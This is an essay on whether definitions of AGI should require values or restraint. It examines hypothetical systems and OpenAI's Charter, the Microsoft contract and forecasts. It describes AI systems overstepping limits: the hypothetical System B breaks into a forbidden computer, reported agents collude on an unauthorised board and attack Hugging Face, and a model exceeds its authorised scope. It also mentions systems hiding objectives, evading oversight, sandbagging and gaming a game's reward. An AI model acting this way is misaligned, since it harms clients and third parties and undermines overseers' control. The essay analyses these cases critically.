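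Geudens argues that any agent that acts has to rank outcomes, so some values must function as axioms in its decisions. Developers, company policies and laws now supply those axioms. A machine that can revise its plans but never its aims has a permanent limit on what it can think about, so Geudens concludes that its intelligence is not general. He illustrates what goes wrong with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because someone gave it that goal.

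Geudens's values condition requires moral judgement rather than any particular values. He distrusts governments and companies as moral guardians, and wants a machine that can tell its makers their goals are foolish. Suppose System A stays out of the forbidden computer because its developers gave it a rule it cannot reconsider. System A then lacks normative generality. If System B thought about the client's rule, decided it was silly and broke in, it might satisfy the condition. The definition would then count B as AGI and exclude A, even though it seemed to require better machines.

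A supporter could answer that B judged badly, since the client was entitled to set the rule. But then the machine must reach the right answers as well as be able to question its goals, and someone has to define those answers, which Geudens wanted to avoid.

It is also unclear how far a machine could question its own goals. To reject a goal as unworthy, it needs some standard of worth, and Geudens accepts that some values always function as axioms. Perhaps the machine could examine each of its values against the others, as people do. That is a sensible account of moral reflection, but it makes normative generality a matter of degree. Many people could not reason themselves out of loving their children, and they are not generally considered less intelligent for it.

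### A precedent in psychology

Psychologists had a similar dispute about human intelligence. Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, starts from the common view that intelligence is the ability to adapt to one's environment. He points to people who score well on intelligence tests and help make the planet less habitable. IQ scores rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century, while people built nuclear weapons, overused antibiotics and caused air pollution, which he says kills about 4.2 million people a year. He argues that if intelligence is adaptation, behaviour that threatens the survival of one's species cannot be a sign of it.

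Sternberg therefore proposes "adaptive intelligence", meaning intelligence used for biological adaptation, which includes changing oneself to suit the environment, changing the environment and finding a new one. He had earlier added wisdom to analytical, creative and practical skills in a broader theory of intelligence, but he came to think that this did not go far enough. Under that theory, someone who designs a weapon that could destroy civilisation, makes sure that it works and arranges for flawless delivery could still count as highly intelligent overall, because the other three skills make up for an extreme lack of wisdom. Only making wisdom a necessary condition would prevent this.

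The weapon-maker resembles System B, but is human and acts on a much larger scale. The 2019 theory might not exclude B, since one break-in does not threaten humanity's survival. Later versions of the theory add requirements. *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment* (2022) refers to making the world better by achieving "a broad, common good". *Are “Extracurricular” Activities Really Extracurricular?* (2024) includes attitudes as well as skills, and extends the benefit to future generations. A ruthless ruler who kept the species alive by terrible means might meet the survival criterion but would fail the common-good criterion.

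Sternberg considers the objection that greed, ideology or short-term thinking explains destructive behaviour better than a lack of intelligence does. He replies that adaptive intelligence requires adaptive behaviour by definition. This defines his term, but people can still doubt that it is the best meaning for "intelligence". He answers those who say that protecting the planet is a question of values by arguing that test-makers also rely on values when they decide that completing a series of numbers shows intelligence.

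That answer only partly succeeds. Sternberg found that Yup'ik children in Alaska could drive a dog sled for miles across frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, on journeys that would kill most of their teachers. This is good evidence that standard tests reflect one culture's idea of which skills matter. But a child could also use the skill of navigating a sled to do harm. Counting more skills as intelligence doesn't establish that an intelligent person must use them well.

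In *It Requires More Than Intelligence to Solve Consequential World Problems*, Funke (2021) agrees with Sternberg that intelligence needs an ethical dimension but says that all intelligence is adaptive. He sees concern for society and human survival as the new element in Sternberg's idea. He quotes a line from Dostoevsky about needing "something more than intelligence to act intelligently", and suggests that this could be values and wisdom. The weapon-maker would then be intelligent but lack values and wisdom. This describes the same person as Sternberg's theory does, without the need to explain how someone with so little intelligence could build such a weapon.

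### Goals that leave the word alone

Many people who want AI to be safe or beneficial do not include those qualities in their definition of intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for "beneficial machines" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that they can be expected to achieve ours. A machine can therefore be very intelligent without being beneficial, and he wrote the book largely to warn about such machines.

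Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in 2024. "Superintelligence" usually means intelligence far beyond that of people, and "safe" specifies which kind the company wants to build. In 2025, Mustafa Suleyman likewise used "humanist superintelligence" to describe very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control. If every superintelligence were safe or humanist by definition, neither adjective would be needed.

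Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the same separation. He adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, then asks which values people should give to intelligent machines. Someone who holds any of these four positions can set as high a standard for values as Peng and colleagues do, but would count System B as a highly capable system that fell short of the goal.

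### Knowing, caring, holding back and sharing values

A values condition may require a machine to know what is right, care about it, act with restraint, or share the values of particular people. Geudens mainly requires knowledge, as does AGI 4 if "ability" is read literally. Peng and colleagues require the machine to care and to share the values of human society. Sternberg's 2019 theory is closest to requiring restraint because its criterion is behaviour, though he is concerned with behaviour that endangers the species.

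Wisdom often includes several of these at once. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) says that practical wisdom includes noticing what is ethically important in a situation, imagining various responses and carrying out the best one. Someone might do the first two perfectly and fail at the third. *The Intelligent Attitude* (2022) describes a model in which concern for others and control of one's emotions affect how far knowledge leads to wise behaviour. Funke adds that a person can know that people have different values without having clear values of their own. A definition of AGI that simply requires "wisdom" could therefore mean any of several things.

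Two more imagined systems help test the conditions. One is an ethics expert that knows what is right in every case and ignores it. The other would do harm if its operators didn't keep it in a sealed network. The table shows whether each system meets the values condition, leaving aside the capability that a definition of AGI would also require.

| Condition | System A | System B | System C | Expert that ignores ethics | Confined system |
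|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what is right | Yes, in this case | Yes, in this case | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Cares about what is right | Unclear | Same as A | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Acts with restraint | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shares particular people's values | Depends on whose | Same as A | Depends on whose | Depends on whose | Depends on whose |

A and B differ only in restraint, so they must have the same knowledge and the same values, even though B broke into the computer. People are often in B's position. A smoker may know as much about lung disease as a non-smoker and care just as much about his health. A definition can therefore include A and exclude B only if it requires restraint, not just knowledge or values.

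The expert that ignores ethics would get full marks in a written ethics exam, which makes it a difficult case for Geudens and for a literal reading of AGI 4. Peng and colleagues would probably detect its disregard for ethics by observing it in a room where nobody had given it a task, unless it recognised the test and behaved well because of it. System C meets the restraint condition but lacks the capability for AGI, so good conduct alone cannot make a system AGI under any of these proposals.

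The confined system shows why a definition has to account for the causes of good conduct. If avoiding harm were enough, the system would meet the values condition while the network was sealed and stop meeting it when somebody opened a connection, though nothing inside it had changed. The proposal by Peng and colleagues is unclear on this point. They want the machine's actions to match society's values and outside systems to constrain those actions, so some of the match could come from the constraints. To learn about the machine's own values, a tester would have to observe it without those constraints, preferably where it can do no real damage.

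### Restraint as part of doing a task well

A supporter of values-based definitions can argue, without using moral theory, that restraint is part of competence. Suppose a gardener is asked to cut down three dead trees and also cuts down a healthy one because it was in the way. He has removed the dead trees, but he has done the job badly. Likewise, the client in the security test asked for a test that left certain computers alone, and System B did not deliver one. If System B regularly breaks such limits, it is bad at much ordinary work, so perhaps it is not generally competent.

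In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) describe a conception of AI alignment that fits this argument. "Alignment" broadly means getting AI to match some target, but they find that researchers use the word for at least three different ideals. Under the one they call Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Alignment in this sense is very close to being good at one's job, and Jha and colleagues connect it with the capability definitions in OpenAI's charter and *Levels of AGI*.

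The argument covers unstated limits as well as written ones. Gabriel recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. He also describes an AI, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Nobody had told it to finish, but anyone who understood the purpose of the game would have known to. Understanding what people mean is a skill, so a capability definition can include it without requiring moral values.

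However, B doesn't lack this skill. It has all of A's capabilities, so it could have tested the network within the limits if it had tried. In the earlier notation, B has high ability $a$ but low willingness $w$ for the task "test the network and leave this computer alone". The argument shows that B performed badly, not that it was unable to perform well, so it supports a restraint condition only in a definition based on what systems actually do for their users. An employer might reasonably prefer such a definition, but someone assessing what B could do in the wrong hands would not, because a small change in B's training or instructions might raise $w$ without changing its abilities.

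The argument also covers only restraint that follows limits the person giving the task has set or would want, and that person may want something harmful. If the client asked for a break-in at a competitor's company, an AI that did it cleanly would be doing the task as intended, and System A would count as unreliable if it refused. This kind of restraint is close to obedience, and it can conflict with the restraint that protects everyone else.

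Jha and colleagues describe a second ideal, Social Judiciousness, which covers harm to other people. A system fails it if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Their examples include recommendation systems that critics blame for addiction or political polarisation. These systems may be maximising clicks just as their designers wish, so making them better at that task could worsen the harm.

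The third ideal is Takeover Avoidance, under which a system is misaligned if it steers towards undesirable effects in the real world. The main fear is that people could lose control of future systems. Such a system might have an incentive to hide its true objective until nobody could interfere. Until then, it could do every task exactly as its users wanted, so perfect performance would not show that it had restraint.

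Jha and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. A chatbot that invents a medical fact does harm through incompetence, and training it to make fewer things up would help. But from the standpoint of Takeover Avoidance, the same training might make a misaligned system more dangerous unless the training were paired with specific countermeasures. A better understanding of its own situation could likewise help such a system evade oversight or deliberately underperform in tests. B's break-in was misdirected competence, since B had the skills to respect the limit. Treating restraint as part of competence gives the right verdict on B's work for the client, but that doesn't imply that more competent systems will generally show more restraint.

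### Whose values?

If a definition requires good values, someone has to decide which values are good. Gabriel asks how people with competing moral views could do this without some imposing theirs on others. The complaints that Jha and colleagues collect under Social Judiciousness show how difficult it would be. Some critics say that AI worsens oppression, while others complain that language models have "woke biases". Under such a definition, two people who agree about everything a machine does could still disagree about whether it is AGI because their politics differ.

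Peng and colleagues answer that the values should be those of human society, and draw on psychological theories of what people everywhere need and want. This gives limited guidance, because people in most societies value both safety and freedom but disagree about which matters more in particular cases. We can know that a machine values both without knowing whether it should report a user's minor crime to the police.

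Another reply is to let the machine learn values from human behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program infers people's apparent goals from what they do. Gabriel points out that this raises the same question again, because someone still has to choose whose behaviour the program learns from and whether to exclude some people, such as those who are plainly unethical. People's choices can also be wrong, so a record of them can't establish what is right.

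The training method can also favour some moral views over others. Gabriel observes that training an AI to get as much reward as possible fits naturally with utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. It is less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which rule out some actions however much good they would do. The client's rule about the forbidden computer is a limit of this kind. If a developer encodes it as a penalty, a large enough reward may outweigh it.

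Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the one true morality. This is a promising way to decide what to build, but it would be awkward in a definition, because revising the principles could change whether a machine was AGI even if the machine stayed the same. Legal adulthood works this way, since a seventeen-year-old can become an adult when a parliament lowers the age of majority, but researchers comparing machines from different years would want a more stable term.

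Supporters of values conditions can also reply that capability definitions are value-laden, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue. But people can check whether a machine does paid work without thinking that paid work is what matters most. They can check a values condition without sharing its values only if it names its standard. People who reject parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could still apply a definition that required a machine to comply with it, though they would disagree about some of its articles. If the definition required only "good values", they would first have to settle what is good.

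The least controversial option is to require the machine to stay within its permissions. People who disagree about religion or taxation can agree that the client was entitled to put a computer off limits and that B ignored the restriction. But someone has to grant the permissions, and Gubrud's war machine has its government's permission for everything it does. To exclude that machine, the definition would have to specify which orders a machine must refuse, and people would disagree about that list for the same moral and political reasons as before.

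## How the definition decides what counts as success

If three companies each set out to build AGI and produce Systems A, B and C respectively, the definition determines which of them succeeded. In the table, the capability definition requires expert-level work in most fields, and the values-based definition also requires restraint.

| System | Capability definition | Values-based definition |
|---|---|---|
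| A: highly capable, restrained | AGI | AGI |
| B: equally capable, unrestrained | AGI | Not AGI |
| C: much less capable, restrained | Not AGI | Not AGI |

The definitions disagree only about B, but this affects how much anyone can learn from a verdict. Under the capability definition, "not AGI" means that a system cannot do enough. Under the values-based definition, it can also mean that a system is very capable but doesn't restrain itself, so someone who reads that a company "has not achieved AGI" can't tell whether the company has a modest office assistant or a machine that breaks into other people's computers. But the verdict "AGI" is more informative under the values-based definition, because it covers conduct as well as ability.

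B and C also receive the same verdict, even though their makers have different work to do. C's makers need to make their system more capable. If B's makers did that, their system would still ignore limits.

### One forecast, two numbers

Priya and Tom are forecasters who agree about everything except the meaning of "AGI". Both think there is a 60% chance that somebody will build a sufficiently capable system by 2035. Both also think that such a system, if it exists, has a 50% chance of being restrained. Priya uses a capability definition, so she reports a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. Tom's definition also requires restraint, so he multiplies:

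$$P(\text{capable and restrained}) = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{restrained} \mid \text{capable}) = 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3.$$

The upright bar means "given that the system is". Tom reports 30%, although both of them give a 30% probability to a system like A, 30% to a system like B, and 40% to neither. A reader who compares the two reported numbers will probably conclude, wrongly, that Tom is more sceptical about progress in AI.

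Priya says there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive and turn out to be unrestrained. Tom says the chance is zero because he doesn't count B as AGI, though he is no less worried about B than Priya is.

Changes in Tom's forecast can also be misleading. Suppose a series of break-ins convinces both forecasters that only one capable system in five would be restrained. Priya's forecast stays at 60%, while Tom's falls to 12%. Someone who used Tom's forecast to decide how urgently to prepare for AGI would feel less urgency even though the outlook had got worse. If better training methods instead raised the chance of restraint to 80%, Tom's forecast would rise to 48%, and AGI would seem to be getting closer although nobody expected capable machines any sooner.

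Now suppose Priya and Tom expect that if capable systems arrive at all, two companies will each build one, instead of only one company doing so, and that each system has an independent 50% chance of being restrained. The chance that at least one is restrained is then 75%, so Tom reports 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. But in two-thirds of the cases he counts as the arrival of AGI, the other company has built a System B. Although every AGI is restrained under Tom's definition, the arrival of AGI doesn't mean that every highly capable system is restrained.

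Priya and Tom could avoid this confusion by publishing both the chance of a capable system and the chance that it would be restrained.

### OpenAI's Charter

Differences like this matter more when someone has promised to act on a forecast. OpenAI did so in its 2018 Charter, which refers to values in several places but not in its definition of AGI.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and its Charter defines AGI within that statement as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Because the definition requires only capability, OpenAI could fail at this mission. A company that built System B would have built AGI in the Charter's sense, but people might be worse off for it. OpenAI also commits itself to the research "required to make AGI safe", which would make little sense if AGI were safe by definition. It says it will try to build "safe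 and beneficial AGI" itself, but it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

The Charter's promise about rivals includes a values condition. OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This condition applies to the people running the project, not to the machine they build, so a conscientious team could still build B by mistake and a careless one could build A by luck. The condition also gives OpenAI a way to avoid this commitment, since a company can easily find reasons to doubt a competitor's values and the Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements".

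According to the Charter, a typical trigger for assisting a rival might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Suppose a suitable rival has a 60% chance of building a sufficiently capable system in that time, and the system would have a 50% chance of being restrained. Under the Charter's capability definition, the chance of success is 60% and OpenAI should help. If the definition also required restraint, the chance would be 30% and OpenAI could keep competing. The less likely the rival's system was to be restrained, the further the project would be from the trigger, even though the rival would then most need help with safety. The capability definition therefore suits the promise's purpose much better.

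OpenAI has since described the promise more loosely. *Planning for AGI and beyond* talks about assisting "other organizations" with safety instead of racing them, but doesn't mention their values. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the mission but doesn't repeat the promise. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman doesn't expressly withdraw the older promise, but the newer wording sets no specific condition that would oblige OpenAI to act.

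*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business. Under a capability definition of AGI, this removes part of the stated standard for success. If AGI had to be restrained by definition, the word would have been mostly redundant. Altman still writes in the 2026 principles that OpenAI needs to "make safe systems", so the company hasn't dropped the aim altogether.

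### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a large amount of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

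The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI almost exactly as the Charter does. Either System A or System B would therefore have ended Microsoft's rights. The contract's wording was also as vague as the Charter's.

In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a later agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about \$100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the usual test of outperforming people at valuable work. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect a profitable year until 2029, so the threshold looked distant. But the agreement required only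 the ability to generate those profits, so the two companies could still have disagreed about whether a new model qualified.

The profit threshold is a strange sign of general intelligence. A system that cured several diseases might not meet it if OpenAI gave the system away, while a narrow program for trading shares might. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI explains that it capped investors' returns partly so that it wouldn't be tempted to deploy something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". The reported agreement apparently turned the total of those capped returns into a target that OpenAI had to reach, on paper at least, before it could declare AGI and be free of Microsoft's claims.

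Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

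A values condition would have changed the incentives in this agreement. If OpenAI had declared System B to be AGI, Microsoft could have cited the break-in and kept collecting its share. Microsoft would have had a financial reason to look for faults in B's conduct, and OpenAI to hide them. Under a capability definition, the panel would have had to decide only how much B could do.

The panel's verdict no longer has these consequences. In February 2026 the companies said their contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same rate but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Quartz (2026) explains that Microsoft's obligations no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved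 AGI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* conclude that the AGI clause is gone, though the announcement doesn't mention it by name.

The April terms were still in force in late October 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft took in \$10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter ending 30 September, but did not disclose how much came from the revenue share and how much from cloud services. Both companies evidently preferred to fix dates and amounts rather than leave them open to a dispute about the meaning of "AGI".

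### Labels that impose duties and labels that give permission

The main practical objection to values-based definitions is that they can exempt a system from AGI safeguards because it lacks the right values. Suppose a law requires anyone who builds AGI to guard it against theft, keep a record of everything it does and report dangerous behaviour. The law covers both A and B under a capability definition, but only A under a values-based one. B's makers could even escape the law by proving that their system ignores its limits.

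Better testing makes this worse. Suppose there are a hundred systems as capable as A and B, half of them restrained, and a test passes all fifty restrained systems and ten of the unrestrained ones. If the duties apply only to systems that pass, they cover those sixty and exempt the forty that testers know to be unrestrained. A perfect test would exempt all fifty unrestrained systems. The law would protect people best if the test couldn't detect a lack of restraint, because the duties would then cover all hundred systems.

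Supporters of values-based definitions can reply that a label may also work as a licence or a prize. A hospital might want to know which systems it can use on patient records without a person approving each step. B shouldn't get that permission, however skilled it is, and neither should C, which would behave well but might misread the records. Both parts of the values-based definition are useful here. Better testing also helps, since ten of the sixty systems licensed under the imperfect test are unrestrained, and a perfect test would exclude them.

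The same goes for a prize. If a foundation offered a billion dollars to whoever built AGI first and judged the entries only on capability, it might pay for B. It would also encourage competitors to spend nothing on restraint, which would not help them win. A values condition would give them a reason to work on restraint, or at least on making their systems seem restrained to the judges.

I think both sides are right about their own cases, because the worst mistake depends on what the label does. A label that imposes duties should cover any system that might be dangerous, since the worst mistake is to leave a dangerous one out. With a label that gives permission, the worst mistake is to let a dangerous system in.

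A legislator could also impose duties on "highly capable systems" and reserve "AGI" for the licence. The objection would then no longer apply, but only because another term would serve as the capability definition. People who write rules would also have to remember which term to use for which purpose. The October 2025 agreement used one verdict for both purposes. The panel's confirmation of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's rights to models built after that point came with safety guardrails. With a values condition, B would not have ended the payments, but it would not have counted as a model built after AGI either, so that mention of guardrails would not have covered it.

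Denying B the label also doesn't change what B can do. Altman wrote on his blog in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", as Euronews reports. A values condition could redirect some of the effort of people who race to build AGI for the prestige of the name, but those who want power can get as much of it from B as from A.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

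OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Brockman told the news conference that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model". He was less guarded in an interview that AGI Society quotes, where he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

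Huang's claim had no such qualifications. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported it on 8 September. Huang's company sells the processors that OpenAI used to train Astra, and he added in his post that 400,000 more were coming online. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already declared AGI once that year, based on the popularity of AI agents. Both claims could be true, but without a definition nobody can check whether they are about the same thing.

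Huang's commercial interest is a reason to ask for the definition, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong. Andrew Ng warns in an undated letter, *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, that the easiest way might be to redefine AGI with a lower bar. He recalls headlines calling a robot "self-aware" because it recognised itself in a mirror. The robot had passed the test, but readers took "self-aware" to mean much more. A values condition raises the bar instead, so it would make success harder to declare.

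AGI Society published its assessment of the claims on 10 September. Since there is no generally accepted test for AGI, it compared Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. One is Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's list of ten very different tasks. They would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus referred to the list in his reply to Huang. The assessment also includes research on the crash rates of Waymo's self-driving cars. This comes closest to measuring conduct, but it still mainly measures competence, because avoiding crashes is part of driving well.

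OpenAI's published results for Astra were uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and check it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several.

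A capability definition also has to specify whether "the system" means the model alone or the model together with its "harness", the software that connects it to a task. ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive version of Chollet's benchmark in which a system gets no instructions and has to work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between requests. If the threshold for AGI were 90% on this test, Astra would fail with the standard harness and pass with the other.

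A values-based definition has the same problem with conduct as with capability, since the surrounding software can affect both. A company could take the higher capability score from one setup and evidence of restraint from another with additional filters, and so describe a combination that nobody had tested. Whoever judges the system needs to assess capability and conduct in the same setup.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, does not treat even a perfect score as proof of AGI. According to Live Science, the organisation notes that the closed puzzle environments lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. The result is still impressive on a definition like Chollet's, which is about learning efficiently, because Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent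 system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet first. Astra looks much less efficient when its training is counted along with its actions in the puzzles.

Other capability definitions also give different verdicts:

- Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived "when we started to have language", meaning with the early large language models. Astra then counts easily, but it isn't a milestone.
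- Chen and colleagues had already concluded in February 2026 that existing models were generally intelligent, so Astra should qualify under their definition too.
- Under the Charter's definition, the verdict depends on how much paid work Astra can do with little supervision. Benchmark scores don't translate directly into a share of paid work, so they leave this open.
- The reported profit threshold would depend on what Astra could earn, which its test scores don't establish either.

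Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* quotes a definition that is harder to classify, under which AGI is the point where "you can trust the output without checking". This could just mean that the system makes few mistakes. System B's report on the client's network might be trustworthy in that sense because every line is accurate, but the client would still need to check how B got the information. If "trust" also covers how the system gets its information, the definition requires restraint.

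### The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two other events of 2026 bear more directly on restraint. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought they did so mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

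The break-in counts slightly in the agents' favour under a capability definition, since getting into a real company's systems took skill and coordination, but heavily against them under a definition that requires restraint. Some of the roughly 500 agents that didn't join may have lacked the skill or never come across the plan, so staying out doesn't count in their favour.

The break-in also shows a practical problem with safeguards that depend on a values-based label. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a law required safeguards only after a system had passed a test of its restraint, they would come too late to prevent damage done during testing. OpenAI reacted to the break-in, not to any verdict about AGI. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work.

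None of this settles whether GPT-6 Astra is restrained, for the reason AGI Society gave about adding up the achievements of different systems. The AISI simulation is better evidence because it tested Astra itself, though with the protective filters switched off. On that evidence, Astra would probably fail a definition that requires the model to be restrained without filters. If the definition applies to the released product, Astra would have to be tested with the filters on.

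GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real case to System B. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Under a capability definition, that failure doesn't affect whether the model is AGI. Someone who already counts GPT-6 Astra as AGI would presumably count its successor too, and would say that OpenAI had built an AGI and decided not to release it. Someone whose definition requires restraint would say that OpenAI had not yet built one.

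The word "reliably" also matters for a values-based definition. A model that stays within its permissions in 99 tasks out of 100 would still exceed them 10,000 times a day if it did a million tasks a day. A definition therefore needs a threshold for restraint as well as one for capability, and a reasonable threshold depends on how widely people will use the system and how much harm each breach could do.

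Altman later made a larger claim about capability, saying at an Amazon Web Services conference on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing that humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) doesn't report him calling them AGI. If he is right, those models will probably meet most capability definitions, but we can't infer from his claim how restrained they will be.

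In a separate discussion in November, he and Brockman both rejected the idea of gradually handing control over to AI, according to Business Today. Brockman also said that researchers may soon learn less from models' written reasoning, because advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down. Written reasoning is one of the few ways to tell whether a system stayed out of a computer because it recognised a limit or because it failed to find a way in. As models improve, it may therefore become harder to establish that they meet a values-based definition, even as it becomes easier to agree that they meet a capability definition.

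## The no-true-Scotsman fallacy and when redefining AGI commits it

Antony Flew first described the fallacy in his 1966 book *God & Philosophy*. Someone claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he hears of Scotsmen who do, he takes the sugar as proof that they are not true Scotsmen. Flew called the resulting claim an "impotent tautology", since it is true by definition.

The better-known version is in Flew's 1975 book *Thinking About Thinking*. A Scottish patriot reads in his Sunday paper about a sex attacker in Sidcup, England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday, the paper reports even worse crimes by Angus McSporran of Aberdeen. The patriot should withdraw his claim or limit it to most Scots. Instead, he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

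Someone commits the no-true-Scotsman fallacy when a counterexample refutes their general claim and, instead of withdrawing it, they use a word such as "true", "real" or "genuine" to exclude the counterexample by definition. The Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* uses swans to show how this makes the claim uninformative. "All swans are white" is a false but informative claim about birds. Someone who hears about Australia's black swans and answers that all true swans are white is saying only that all white swans are white.

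People make this move because they want to keep using the original claim. *Dissolving Scotsmen*, an essay on an online forum, asks what we would do differently if the patriot were right. Detectives could spend less time on Scottish suspects, for example, and schools might prefer Scottish teachers. These conclusions depend on how people from Scotland in general behave, not just those who live up to the patriot's ideal. The essay therefore treats the fallacy as equivocation, the use of a word in two senses within one argument. "No AGI would attack people" can mislead in the same way. If it were true of every highly capable system, governments could spend less on guarding against such systems, but not if it were true only of the well-behaved ones.

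### Persuasive definitions

In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the related idea of a persuasive definition, which changes what a familiar word applies to but keeps the approval or disapproval the word carries. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* recounts his example of two people discussing a friend. One says the friend lacks culture, because he has little education and makes few literary references. The other answers that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a far deeper culture than many educated people. Both use "culture" as praise, and the second speaker is trying to redirect that praise.

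In *Persuasive Definition*, Aberdein (1997) quotes a cruder case from an Aldous Huxley novel. A character complains that brewers' trade papers are full of praise for "true temperance", which turns out to mean a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

Unlike a no-true-Scotsman move, a persuasive definition doesn't require a refuted claim. The brewers could praise true temperance without having said anything false about temperate people, and a values-based definition of AGI can likewise be persuasive without committing the fallacy. Its effect would be unusual, because people associate "AGI" with both prestige and danger. Denying System B the label takes some prestige from its makers but may also make B sound less dangerous.

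Aberdein thinks some persuasive definitions are legitimate. Gandhi reportedly defined victory as requiring that the defeated side not hate the victor, which is unlikely to mislead anyone. The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed that a redefinition may settle borderline cases if some theory supports it, but may not turn a clear case into a clear non-case. Aberdein objects that people can create borderline cases. For example, B is a clear case of AGI to anyone who thinks only of capability. Once a few writers publish theories that exclude B, it becomes a disputed case, and those writers can claim to be only settling a dispute.

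Aberdein asks the speaker to make clear that the new definition depends on a theory, to justify it to the listener, and to explain why the new meaning should take over the old word rather than get a new one. The last requirement is hard for values-based definitions to meet because phrases such as "safe AGI" are already available. But capability definitions may need a defence too. As ICAR points out, the first speaker in Stevenson's example also relies on a definition that suits his purpose, though Stevenson accuses only the second of doing so.

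### When "not truly" is a fair reply

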